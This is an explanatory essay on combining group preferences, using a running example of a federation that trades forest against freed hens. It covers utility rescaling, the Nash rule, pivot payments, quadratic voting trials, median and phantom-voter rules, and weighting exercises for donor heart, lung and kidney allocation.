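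Arrow raised the general objection in 1951 that adding a feasible option can change somebody's best or worst outcome and so reverse the group's ranking of two other options. This can happen in the federation if the delegate rescales everyone for each new set of offers. When the only choice is between the company's offer and no deal, each member's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0. Ana and Ben outvote Chloe, and the delegate accepts. Now suppose the company adds a second proposal, to spare 10 hectares if the federation lets it put 100 thousand freed hens back in cages. Ana loses 90 points on this, Ben loses 60 and Chloe gains 60, and the group ranks it last by a wide margin. But it stretches Ana's scale to 94 points, Ben's to 61 and Chloe's to 71. The original offer now scores 4/94 + 1/61 − 11/71, or about −0.10, relative to no deal, and the delegate turns it down, so a company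 could use a second proposal to get out of its own offer.

One reply is that the extra options are relevant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* borrows an example from Pearce in which five kindergarten children rank two plans. Four prefer the first plan and one prefers the second, so the rankings alone favor the first. But the four get 1,001 toys each under the first plan and 1,000 under the second, while the fifth child dies under the first and is cured under the second. Anyone who learns this would favor the second plan. To express how much more the fifth child has at stake in terms of preferences, we have to include other imaginable plans, such as ones where each of the other children dies. Compared with those, the loss of one toy is small.

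The same paper proves two versions of the 0–1 rule. One scales each member by the options currently on the menu and the other by all the options possible in that kind of situation. Its proofs cover groups like Ana, Ben and Chloe, in which no choice matters to Ben alone, whereas Börgers and Choo, and Karni and Weymark, assume that every member cares about some choice that leaves the others indifferent. In both versions, adding an option can change the ranking of the others only if it falls outside some member's existing range. Under equal variance, even a middling option can change the ranking, because it changes the spread of a member's scores.

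*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* recommends scaling by the menu in bargaining, where fairness depends on what the parties could get from each other. For policymaking, it recommends scaling by all possible options, because decisions arrive one at a time and should be consistent. The federation's delegate bargains but also receives offers one at a time, and the caged-hens trick works only if the scales change with the menu, so the second recommendation suits a mandate better. The paper also warns that a planner who can choose the context for each case can justify almost any decision. A federation that adopts the 0–1 rule should therefore write the ranges into the mandate before the talks begin, and expect Ana to argue for a range of 10 thousand hens and Chloe for a range of 100 thousand.

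Critics also doubt that one person's best option means as much as another's. Fleurbaey and Zuber cite an example from the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a rich and a poor person both face gambles over one dollar. On 0–1 scales, winning the dollar counts the same for both. Defenders such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal reply that the scales treat the two people equally because that is fair, not because the two feel the same.

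*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives an example where rescaling can reverse the ranking of two pricing schemes. A monopolist can either charge students and adults different prices or charge everyone the same. Separate prices give students a surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) of $10,000 and adults $61,250. A single price gives students $2,500 and adults $80,000, so consumers as a whole are $11,250 better off. But as a share of what each group would get if the good were free, the students' surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.06, while the adults' rises only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are of equal size, the 0–1 rule therefore ranks separate prices higher, giving the students' loss of $7,500 more weight than the adults' gain of $18,750. That seems right if students have little money, but wrong if they just don't care much about the product.

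Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a scale that doesn't need a best option, which helps when the good is income, since income has no upper limit. They give everyone's utility function the same level and the same slope at the poverty line. Every risk-averse person below the line then has a stronger claim to an extra dollar than anyone above it. The federation could do something similar by choosing a reference package and treating it as equally valuable to every member. If the package were one hectare and 4 thousand hens, the rate would be 4, and the company couldn't change it by adding proposals. Members would still have to agree on the package.

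### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

John Nash's 1950 bargaining rule avoids the need for rescaling. The group multiplies together each member's gain over having no deal and picks the option with the largest product. If Chloe scored everything ten times higher, every product would be ten times larger and the same option would win.

Suppose the company agrees to settle a separate dispute by paying for 10 hectares of new forest, 40 thousand freed hens, or any proportional mix of the two. For each mix, the table shows each member's gain, the product of those gains, and the rate at which a group following the rule would make a small trade from that point.

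| Package | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Product | Rate (thousand hens per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 thousand hens | 40 | 40 | 40 | 64,000 | 7 |
| 5 hectares and 20 thousand hens | 25 | 40 | 100 | 100,000 | 4 |
| 10 hectares | 10 | 40 | 160 | 64,000 | 2.29 |

The product is largest for the even mix. If the group adds linear utilities instead, its exchange rate is fixed. At a rate of 7 it takes all forest, at 2.29 it takes all hens, and at 4 it doesn't care which mix it gets. The Nash rule leads to a compromise because its rate changes with the package. As the package shifts towards forest, Ana's gain shrinks, and each further loss to her counts for more. A delegate who follows the rule therefore can't use a single rate throughout the talks and needs to keep track of what each member has gained so far.

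The Nash rule also cannot assess the company's original offer, because Chloe loses from it and so there is no product of gains to maximise. Used inside a group, the rule in effect gives each member a veto over any deal that is worse for them than no deal. The federation would therefore have to refuse every swap of forest for hens at less than 16 thousand hens per hectare.

Another drawback is that no group can follow the Nash rule and also rank gambles by expected utility, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proves. In Diamond's coin-toss example, each option helps only one of two members, so the product of their gains is 0 for either option. Tossing a coin between the options gives each member half of a full gain on average, for a product of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). The group therefore prefers the toss to either of its results. That may be fair, but a delegate who saw the coin land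 would have the same reason to ask for another toss.

The Nash rule also compares members, if *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* is right about what a comparison is. The paper defines utilities as comparable if some change adds one unit to everybody's score. On the 0–1 scales with ranges of 10 and 10, that change is the full package of 10 hectares and 10 thousand hens. Under the Nash rule, it is an equal percentage increase in everybody's gain. Maximizing the product of gains also maximizes the sum of their logarithms, and a 10 percent rise in a gain adds the same amount to its logarithm whoever receives it. The rule therefore counts a 10 percent larger gain for Ana as equal to a 10 percent larger gain for Chloe, even when Chloe has already gained four times as much.

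The paper proves that in a sufficiently diverse group whose members rank gambles by expected utility, every sum of comparable utilities is Harsanyi's sum, the 0–1 sum, the Nash rule or a simple combination of them. It offers no way to choose among these and says that the choice needs further economic or moral reasons. The only groups without a common unit are those whose members are too divided, for example where no possible change would please everyone. The federation's members aren't too divided, since all three want more forest and more free hens.

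### A trial with heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, rescaled and averaged the trade-offs of real people to get a single utility function for judging policies on who receives donor hearts in the United States. They asked people to compare results for the whole system rather than to decide which patient should come first. Each question showed two results, described by six objectives, and people chose the one they preferred or said it was too close to call.

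Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey. An algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers and stopped once it had estimated the person's weights precisely enough. This took 39.8 questions on average (standard deviation 12.7, range 17 to 74). The researchers excluded people who gave up, which happened after 8.3 questions on average. The mean weights, scaled to add up to 1, were as follows.

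| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of waiting patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
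| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Participants' weights varied widely. For patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation exceeds the mean of 0.10. Since weights can't be negative, this suggests that most participants gave this objective little weight and a few gave it a lot, so the mean probably describes few of them.

To test the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more randomly chosen questions. The person's own weights predicted 75.8 percent of the answers, or 80.0 percent excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. Counting misses of at most 0.1 on the utility scale as correct raised these figures to 91.2 and 93.6 percent. Thirteen participants had explained their choices in writing, so the researchers also gave language models those participants' explanations and earlier answers. The best model predicted 79.2 percent of their answers, compared with 82.3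 percent for the simple weights. These are good results for a linear utility function, though about one answer in five still went against the person's own weights.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights, which they note requires a common normalisation. They had scaled each objective to run from 0 to 1, and they then rescaled each participant's six weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives every list of weights the same length. They note that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1. These two options correspond to the federation's two recipes. If every combination of results is possible, weights that add up to 1 are equivalent to the 0–1 scale, and if the objectives vary independently and equally, weights of equal length are equivalent to the equal-variance scale. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, with ranges of 10 and 10, they give 2.95 and 2.64 respectively.

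The choice of rule can matter more with six objectives. Under the equal-length rule, a participant who cares equally about all six gets a weight of 0.41 on each, or 2.45 in total, while a participant who cares about only one gets a single weight of 1. This rule therefore gives generalists more total weight than the other rule does.

The researchers then used the averaged utility function to train an allocation policy and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95 percent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current American policy. The normalisation is very unlikely to have decided that result, because the new policy did better on five of the six objectives and worse only on distance (731 miles per heart against 610). A policy that simply picks the patient with the most life years to gain achieved 92 percent. It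 did slightly better than the new policy on life years and the overall transplant rate but worse for both groups of disadvantaged patients, so which of the two scores higher depends on how much weight the average gives to participants who cared about those patients.

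## Making members pay for influence

Rescaling stops members from gaining by inflating all their utilities, but Chloe can still claim that a hectare is worth 30 thousand hens to her when it is really worth 16 thousand. Members who want to sway the delegate have a reason to exaggerate, and they lose nothing by doing so. Many economists therefore judge how much people care only by what they give up to get their way. They would have the federation require members to give up money, or votes from a limited stock, to influence the delegate.

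### Adding up willingness to pay

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a shared good, such as street lighting, a community should buy. Each resident names the most they would pay for one more lamp, and the community adds lamps until the sum of these amounts falls to the price of a lamp. The amounts are added because all the residents benefit from the same lamp.

The federation can treat forest and hens in the same way. Suppose its members would pay the following amounts.

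| | To save a hectare | To free a thousand hens | Value of 5 thousand hens for a hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €10 | €10 | +€40 |
| Ben | €40 | €10 | +€10 |
| Chloe | €43.64 | €2.73 | −€30 |
| Total | €93.64 | €22.73 | +€20 |

Each member's two prices match their own exchange rate (Chloe's are still 16 to 1). The group's rate is 93.64/22.73, or 4.12 thousand hens per hectare, so the delegate accepts the company's offer.

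This is Harsanyi's weighted sum measured in euros, and it treats a euro as worth the same to every member. Suppose Chloe inherits a fortune, and each euro now matters a tenth as much to her. She will pay ten times as much for everything, €436 for a hectare and €27 for a thousand hens. Her own rate stays at 16, but the group's rate rises to 10.29 and the delegate turns the offer down, although nobody has changed their mind about forest or hens. Casella and Sanchez object in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that payments tie people's influence on a shared decision to their economic power.

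Samuelson himself doubted that anyone could collect honest figures. Residents will understate what a lamp is worth to them if the community bills them according to their answers, and those who want the lamp will overstate its worth if it doesn't.

### Charging members who change the decision

In the early 1970s the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way around Samuelson's problem, building on William Vickrey's work on auctions. In the pivot mechanism, the federation charges a member only if that member's figure changes the decision, and the charge equals the net loss that the change causes everyone else.

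| | Stated value | Total of the other two | Decision without this member | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +40 | −20 | Refuse | €20 |
| Ben | +10 | +10 | Accept | 0 |
| Chloe | −30 | +50 | Accept | 0 |

Without Ana, the delegate would refuse the offer. Her €40 changes the decision to acceptance, which leaves Ben and Chloe a net €20 worse off, so she pays €20 and still comes out €20 ahead. Chloe could block the deal by claiming to lose more than €50. But she would then have to pay the €50 that Ana and Ben would lose between them, to avoid a loss of €30, so she does better to tell the truth and pay nothing.

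The same reasoning works for any set of figures. The other members' figures determine the price a member must pay to reverse the decision, and the member's own figure determines only whether they pay it. An honest member pays exactly when the reversal is worth more to them than the price. This is true whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategyproof, meaning that no member can ever gain by misreporting.

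The federation now holds €20, but sharing it among the members would give Ben a reason to lie. Suppose each member gets a third, or €6.67. Ben can then gain by increasing Ana's payment. If he claims to lose 9 from the deal when he really gains 10, the total is still positive, at +1, so the delegate still accepts, but Ana now pays €39 and Ben's share rises to €13. No rule can always choose the option with the larger total, make honesty the best policy whatever the others report, and hand back exactly what it collects. The usual advice is to send the money to someone outside the group.

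In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that the payments can balance if honesty only has to be each member's best choice on average, given what they expect of the others. But some members may then do worse than if they had stayed out. Casella and Sanchez list unwillingness to take part, bankruptcy and collusion among the known problems of such mechanisms.

Collusion is easy here. Suppose a deal is worth +1 to Ana, +1 to Ben and −30 to Chloe. If Ana and Ben both claim +100, the delegate accepts the deal, and neither pays anything, because the delegate would have accepted it on the other's claim alone.

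### Votes that cost their square

A federation could instead let its members buy and sell ordinary votes. But a vote is worth something only when it changes the result, so its value depends on who holds the others. Casella and Sanchez cite earlier work by Casella and others showing that in a large electorate, a competitive market for votes followed by majority voting leaves people worse off than no market would.

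Quadratic voting replaces the market with a fixed price list. A member who casts *v* votes for or against a proposal pays *v*² euros, so one vote costs €1, two cost €4 and three cost €9. The side with more votes wins.

Because the price is the square of the number of votes, the cost of each extra vote rises steadily. Suppose a member would gain *s* euros from getting their way, and each extra vote raises the chance of that by *q*. An extra vote is then worth *qs* euros. A member with *v* votes pays 2*v* euros per vote for a small amount more, so they stop buying when 2*v* = *qs*, or *v* = *qs*/2. If *q* is the same for everybody, votes are proportional to stakes. With *q* at 10 percentage points, Ana buys 2 votes for the company's offer, Ben buys 0.5 for it and Chloe buys 1.5 against it. The offer wins by 1 vote, just as it won by €20 in the sum of willingness to pay.

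Other pricing rules distort the result. If the cost were the cube of the number of votes bought, members would buy votes in proportion to the square root of their stakes, and two members with €10 each at stake would outvote one with €30 at stake (√10 + √10 ≈ 6.32, against √30 ≈ 5.48). If every vote cost the same, a member would buy either none or as many as they could afford.

Quadratic voting also solves the refund problem. Each member's payment depends only on their own votes, so the federation can divide it equally among the other members without anyone's votes affecting their own refund.

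The weak step is the assumption that *q* is the same for everybody, which is wrong in a group of three. If Chloe guesses that Ana and Ben will cast 2.5 votes between them, she can buy slightly more than 2.5 votes for about €6.25 and avoid a €30 loss.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, proved that the expected loss from wrong decisions, as a share of what is at stake, shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The proof assumes a choice between two options and a stake for each voter drawn independently from the same bounded distribution. Voters know the distribution and their own stake but nobody else's. Everyone votes, pays in money, and chooses the number of votes that is best for them given how the others behave. The model also smooths the outcome slightly when the vote is nearly tied.

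They also proved that the simple argument for quadratic voting isn't quite right, because voters don't all have the same chance of tipping the result. When stakes are balanced between the options, votes are nearly proportional to stakes. When the average voter leans one way, this still holds except among voters at the far end of the losing side. If the blurred zone around a tie is narrow enough, a voter with almost the most extreme stake possible buys enough votes to overturn the result alone. The winning side has to buy enough votes to deter everyone else from doing this, but not so many that an upset becomes impossible, because then nobody would bother to pay. The chance that a group contains such an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to its size.

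Members of large groups pay very little. In an evenly divided group of 10,000, where each person typically gains $100 if one side wins and loses $100 if the other does, Lalley and Weyl's formula implies that such a person would spend about 20 cents on votes. People probably wouldn't calculate carefully over 20 cents. In *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* (2017), Kaplow and Kominers object that the main papers on quadratic voting mostly assume full turnout and hyper-rational voters. In real elections, motives outside these models largely determine who turns out, and Kaplow and Kominers think it plausible that the same motives also affect how people vote.

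### Free credits

To stop rich members from buying more influence, a group can give everybody the same number of free credits to spend across several proposals. Casting n votes on a proposal still takes n² credits, so a member with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one proposal or 5 votes on each of four.

Casella and Sanchez work out how members should spend the credits, using a model that Weyl suggested to them. If every vote has the same chance of tipping any proposal, a member should shift credits between proposals until the last credit spent on each brings the same benefit. That happens when the member's votes on each proposal are proportional to their stake in it. The squares of the votes must add up to 100, so every member's list of votes has the same length, 10 (the square root of the sum of squares).

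Suppose the federation holds two separate ballots, one on saving 10 hectares and one on freeing 10 thousand hens.

| | Votes for forest | Votes for hens | Credits spent on forest and hens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7.07 | 7.07 | 50 and 50 |
| Ben | 9.70 | 2.43 | 94.1 and 5.9 |
| Chloe | 9.98 | 0.62 | 99.6 and 0.4 |
| Total | 26.75 | 10.12 | |

The vote totals imply a rate of 26.75/10.12, or 2.64 thousand hens per hectare. Variance normalisation gave the same rate for the same amounts. Free credits are therefore another way of normalising, in which members do the rescaling themselves as they fill in their ballots.

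Using credits also loses some of the information that the price was supposed to provide. A member who cares passionately about both causes and one who is almost indifferent to both get 100 credits each, so if their exchange rates match, they cast the same ballot. Credits show how much a member cares about forest compared with hens, but not how much Chloe cares compared with Ana. Payments in money did reflect that, but they also depended on Chloe's wealth.

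As with any normalisation, the result depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the federation adds a ballot on cleaning up 10 kilometres of river. As before, Ana would give up 16 thousand hens for a kilometre and Chloe 1 thousand, and Ben doesn't care about rivers. Ana spends nearly all her credits on the river, which leaves her enough for only 0.62 votes on each of the other two causes. The rate between forest and hens rises from 2.64 to 5.53, so the delegate would now refuse the company's 5 thousand hens. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore change the rate without changing the questions on forest and hens.

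The members' honesty also depends on the group deciding each proposal separately. If Ana knows that the delegate will divide one total by the other to get an exchange rate, she gains by putting all her credits on hens, because that would lower the rate from 2.64 to 1.51, closer to the 1 she wants. Free credits work better for choosing among causes than for setting an exchange rate between them.

### Trials of quadratic voting

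*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) tested whether quadratic votes carry more information than ordinary survey answers. The researchers randomly assigned people to a survey in which they bought votes with a fixed budget or to a comparable one with Likert scales, which ask people to rate how strongly they agree or disagree. They reported initial evidence that the quadratic survey gave a clearer picture of the respondents with the most intense preferences.

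Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, in *Who cares?*, checked the answers against behaviour. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 American adults about ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and the minimum wage. One group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. A second group also rated how important each issue was to them, and a third spread 100 credits over the ten policies at a quadratic price. The respondents then said how much of an imagined $100 lottery prize they would give to a campaign group for or against gun control or immigration.

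Votes cast with credits predicted donations better than ratings did. On guns, the gap in donations between people at opposite ends of the scale was 0.59 standard deviations larger with credits than with plain ratings, and on immigration it was 0.37 larger. Adding the importance question to plain ratings widened the gap by only 0.20 and 0.19. Four months later, 1,569 respondents took part again and could write to their senators about two bills. The votes predicted the length of letters about abortion much better than ratings did, but no better for letters about the minimum wage. The credit version also took some respondents more effort, and 6 percent dropped out of it, compared with 1 percent in the other versions.

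This is good evidence that people spend credits on what they care about. But the votes didn't decide anything, so nobody had a strategic reason to misuse them. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn against assuming that two people who each spend 9 credits on a policy care about it equally.

In May 2016 Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Everyone said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. Half then used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, each on a different proposition. To give the votes some consequences, the researchers promised $250 to an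 organisation working for any proposition that passed.

All four results were the same as under majority voting, though the immigration proposition lost by only 124.6 to 124.4. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new samples from the 313 usable responses. A minority won at least one proposition in about 30 percent of the samples, averaged over four assumptions about how people use their votes. They used the 100 points to measure how much of the possible gain over random decisions each system achieved. Quadratic voting achieved 98 percent and majority voting 94 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

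When the simulated voters used the votes that respondents had actually cast, minority victories produced a lower point total than majority voting in 36 percent of the samples where they occurred. One reason is that 40 percent of respondents put a single heavy vote on their favourite cause, while the theory recommended this for only 24 percent. The study also measured gains in normalised points, with 100 for each person, so it can't show whether people with more at stake overall got their way more often.

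In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias tested whether elected representatives respond to quadratic votes. They surveyed residents of Gabba Ward in Brisbane, Australia, about ten issues through an online portal and gave councillors a summary of either quadratic votes or ratings. Councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely in both groups, with a slope of 0.74 for quadratic votes and 0.71 for ratings (a slope of 1 would mean that the two moved in step). The pilot, planned for 26 councillors, was too small to detect anything but a large difference. The paper also describes the randomisation inconsistently, first as by citizen and later as by suburb, so the result is weak evidence either way.

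### Secret ballots and collusion

The best-known use of quadratic voting in politics comes from Colorado. KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) reports that Democratic lawmakers there had used it since 2019 to help decide which bills should advance. Legislators received links to a website that listed pending bills in four categories. RadicalxChange, the outside organisation that ran the website, added up the votes, sent back the totals and destroyed the individual score sheets.

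The Public Trust Institute, an advocacy group, and a citizen, David Fornof, sued. The lawmakers argued that they had held no meeting, since each had voted alone, and that the ranking was only a snapshot of support for bills that still had to go through public debate. In the Denver District Court's *Order re Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), Judge David Goldberg rejected both arguments. He found that passing votes through a vendor was a meeting, and that ranking bills anonymously was adopting a position by secret ballot, which state law forbids. He barred the lawmakers from using the system without full transparency, but called quadratic voting itself "a useful and legally acceptable practice". RadicalxChange kept no score sheets, so the Colorado case shows that politicians will use credits but not whether they spend them as the theory predicts.

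The lawmakers had called anonymity a critical component of the exercise. In theory, it makes deals to trade votes hard to keep. Suppose Ana cared only about hens and Chloe only about forest. Each would cast 10 votes for her own cause. If they agreed to split their credits evenly between the two causes, each would cast 7.07 votes for each cause. Each cause would then get 14.14 votes, 41 percent more than before, at Ben's expense. But each woman would be tempted to accept the other's votes and still spend all her own credits on her own cause. They could check each other's votes on an open ballot but not on a secret one.

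In the money version, a rich member could also get friends to vote on their behalf. Ten votes cost one person €100, but ten people casting one vote each pay only €10 in total. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimated the damage from collusion and from voters who depart from the model. He concluded that both usually make decisions worse, but not by much in plausible cases, and that rival mechanisms are far more fragile. His estimates rely on approximations rather than full proofs, and they concern large populations. On a federation's board of a dozen people, two colluders are a sixth of the board.

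A group that answers to the public or to a wider membership must therefore choose between secret ballots, which deter deals, and open ballots, which let people hold their representatives to account. A federation's ordinary members could reasonably vote in secret, but they might want to know how their elected board voted.

### Linking many decisions

Credits make members choose between issues, and a group can do the same without setting a price. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), as summarised by Casella and Sanchez, proved a general version of this. If people state their priorities over many similar decisions, and their answers must match the known spread of preferences, the group can get them to answer truthfully with almost no loss in decision quality. The result becomes exact only as the number of decisions grows without limit.

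Suppose the delegate expects 30 unrelated offers this year, and the federation knows that a typical member feels strongly about one offer in three. Each member gets ten "strong" labels and must use them all. If Chloe labels a minor offer as strong, she has to label an important one as weak, so she has no reason to exaggerate overall.

Some mislabelling remains. A member who feels strongly about 13 offers has to call three of them weak, and one who feels strongly about 7 has to call three minor offers strong. The typical mismatch is about 2.6 labels out of 10 with 30 offers, and would be about 26 out of 1,000 with 3,000 offers.

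Unlike the pivot mechanism and quadratic voting, the quota requires the federation to know how often members feel strongly. It also gives everyone the same number of strong labels, so a member who feels strongly more often than the others can't show it. And it works only if each member cares more about some offers than others. If all 30 offers were to free 5 thousand hens for a hectare of forest, Chloe would mind each one equally, and the delegate couldn't use her labels to decide which to refuse. The method could therefore work for a federation whose delegate bargains over forests, hens, rivers and a dozen other causes, but not for one that needs a single rate between two values.

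## Combining the stated rates directly: medians and averages

Every method so far requires measuring how much each member cares, using a rescaled utility function, euros or votes. The federation could skip that step and combine the rates its members have stated. Ana, Ben and Chloe want at least 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 hens for a hectare of forest, and the delegate needs a single rate.

Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, proposed that whole societies vote on such rates, such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using a gallon of gasoline. They expect a shared rate to prevent wasted effort. Suppose one person could easily cut trash but concentrates on saving gasoline, while another could easily save gasoline but concentrates on cutting trash. Both might prefer that each made the easy cut, and a shared rate would lead them to do so.

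When the federation works with rates, its members also no longer have to agree on the best and worst possible outcomes, and Chloe's inheritance gives her no extra influence. But this method doesn't compare how strongly Ana and Chloe feel.

### The median

The median is the middle rate when the rates are put in order, which here is Ben's 4. Counting in hectares per thousand hens reverses the order but leaves Ben in the middle, so the median, unlike the plain average, is the same rate in either unit. A group with an even number of members has two middle rates and needs a rule for choosing between them. "Take the lower one" would make the result depend on the unit again, because the lower rate in hens is the higher one in hectares.

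A delegate who uses the median decides every small offer as a majority vote would. For example, Ana and Ben want to sell a hectare for 5 thousand hens, but Ben and Chloe don't want to sell one for 3 thousand. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that with an odd number of members, the median is the only value that most members consider not too high and most consider not too low.

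The median also gives members no reason to exaggerate. If Ana claims that a hectare is worth only 100 hens to her, the median is still 4. She can move it only by claiming more than 4, which takes it further from her own rate. Chloe, whose rate is above 4, can also only move the median away from her own rate, and Ben already has the rate he wants.

This argument assumes that members have single-peaked preferences, meaning each has a favourite group rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it on either side. The federation's members have such preferences if the company's offers don't depend on the mandate. A delegate with a rate of 4 refuses offers between 1 and 4 that Ana would have taken, and a delegate with a rate of 7 also refuses those between 4 and 7.

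If the company adapts its offers, Ana's favourite group rate may no longer be her own exchange rate. Suppose the company would free as many as 10 thousand hens for a hectare, but it knows the mandate and offers just enough for the delegate to accept. Ana then wants the delegate to insist on nearly 10 thousand, because a deal at 1 thousand gains her almost nothing. Under the median, she still has no reason to lie about the mandate she wants, but the rate she reports is no longer what a hectare is worth to her.

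### Phantom voters

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) that few other rules have this protection against lying. He considered rules under which each member names only a favourite rate. If such a rule is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, treats members alike and never picks a rate when everyone would prefer another, it must pick the median of the members' ballots and a smaller number of fixed ballots. Later writers call the fixed ballots phantom voters, and the federation could have two of them.

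| Phantom ballots | All five ballots in order | Group's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1,000 | 0, 1, 4, 16, 1,000 | 4 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 16 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 16 | 3 |
| 10 and 10 | 1, 4, 10, 10, 16 | 10 |

Two phantom votes at 10 set the rate at 10 unless all three members want a lower rate or all three want a higher one. A federation can therefore build a presumption in favour of forest into its rules without giving any member a reason to lie.

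Somewhat more rules are strategyproof if every member dislikes a rate that is too high exactly as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, found that the additional rules are medians of this kind in which a small change in a member's stated rate can make the group's rate jump.

Members who find it hard to name an exact rate could report a range. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that only one strategyproof rule for combining ranges is efficient and treats members alike. That rule takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends, and it needs an odd number of members.

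### What the median ignores

If Chloe's rate rose from 16 to 1,600 thousand hens, the delegate would still sell a hectare for 5 thousand. The median does not depend on how far a member's rate lies from the middle, so it gives no extra weight to extreme rates, whether they are exaggerated or sincere.

The median can also change sharply when a group is divided. Suppose a federation has 101 members, 51 with a rate of 1 and 50 with a rate of 16. The median is 1, but if one member switches from 1 to 16, the median becomes 16.

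Adding phantom votes to the median can protect minorities. With up to 10 hectares and 10 thousand hens at stake, Ana would put 50 percent of a fixed budget of points on forest, Ben 80 percent and Chloe 94 percent. Adding phantoms at 33 and 67 percent makes the median 67 percent, which corresponds to 2 thousand hens per hectare. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows that the median with evenly spaced phantoms is the only strategyproof rule that is also proportional. For example, if one member wanted to spend everything on forest and two wanted to spend everything on hens, forest would get a third of the budget, whereas the plain median would give it nothing. However, members' budget shares depend on how much is at stake, so the resulting rate does too. With up to 40 thousand hens at stake, the same rule gives 4 thousand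 hens per hectare.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean of three rates is the cube root of their product. For the federation, the product is 1 × 4 × 16 = 64, so the mean is 4 thousand hens per hectare. In hectares per thousand hens, the product is 1/64 and the mean is 0.25, which is the same rate. The geometric mean gives the same answer in both units because it averages ratios. Ben's rate is four times Ana's and Chloe's is four times Ben's, so Ben's rate is the mean.

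Unlike the median, the geometric mean depends on the size of every member's rate. If one member of the divided federation switched camps, the mean would move only from 3.95 to 4.06. But because every rate counts, a member can also shift the mean by exaggerating. If Chloe claimed 32 instead of 16, it would rise to 5.04, and the delegate would turn down the company's 5 thousand hens.

Members who don't care about a value at all cause a worse problem. Ben doesn't care about rivers, so his rate for a kilometre of clean river is 0 hens, which makes the product of the members' rates zero. The delegate would then give up the river for nothing, although Ana wants 16 thousand hens for each kilometre.

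The best-known use of the geometric mean for setting priorities is in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare items two at a time on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). Their answers are rarely fully consistent. Someone might call forest 3 times as important as hens, hens 3 times as important as hedgerows, and forest 5 times as important as hedgerows, although the first two answers imply 9. One common way to reconcile the answers is to take the geometric mean of each item's comparisons, including a 1 for the comparison with itself. That gives 2.47 for forest, 1 for hens and 0.41 for hedgerows. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10.

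Practitioners usually combine a group's answers by taking the geometric mean of the rates stated for each pair, so the result doesn't depend on which item comes first in the question. The scale can distort the result. If it stops at 9, Chloe can't enter 16, and entering 9 instead lowers the federation's rate from 4 to 3.30.

### Setting weights for donor organs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US rules for allocating donor organs, has used AHP to ask the people affected about their priorities. It wanted to replace hard boundaries between classes of patients with a score that sums points for several attributes. The weights are exchange rates because they determine how much better one patient's chances after a transplant must be to outweigh another patient's greater urgency.

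Alcorn's *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2020) reports on the exercise for lungs, in which 196 people compared six attributes, taking 8 minutes on average. Of the participants, 44 percent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 percent were patients or recipients' families. After the analysts gave six groups of participants equal weight, priority for patients under 18 came first with 22 percent, followed by survival after the transplant with 19 percent and urgency with 18 percent. The network's Lung Committee had put urgency first, at 27 percent, and given survival only 10 percent. The committee therefore weighted urgency 2.7 times as heavily as survival, while the participants weighted the two about equally. The score proposed a year later gave survival and urgency 25 percent each, according to the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021).

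Counting the groups equally was itself a choice of weights. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin 2022) describes an exercise with 431 participants, of whom 65 percent were hospital professionals and about 1 percent were from the general public. Weighting each group equally made each member of the public count dozens of times as much as a hospital professional, while weighting each person equally would let hospital professionals dominate the result. Both reports give results under both weightings and remind the committees that the exercise was not an opinion survey.

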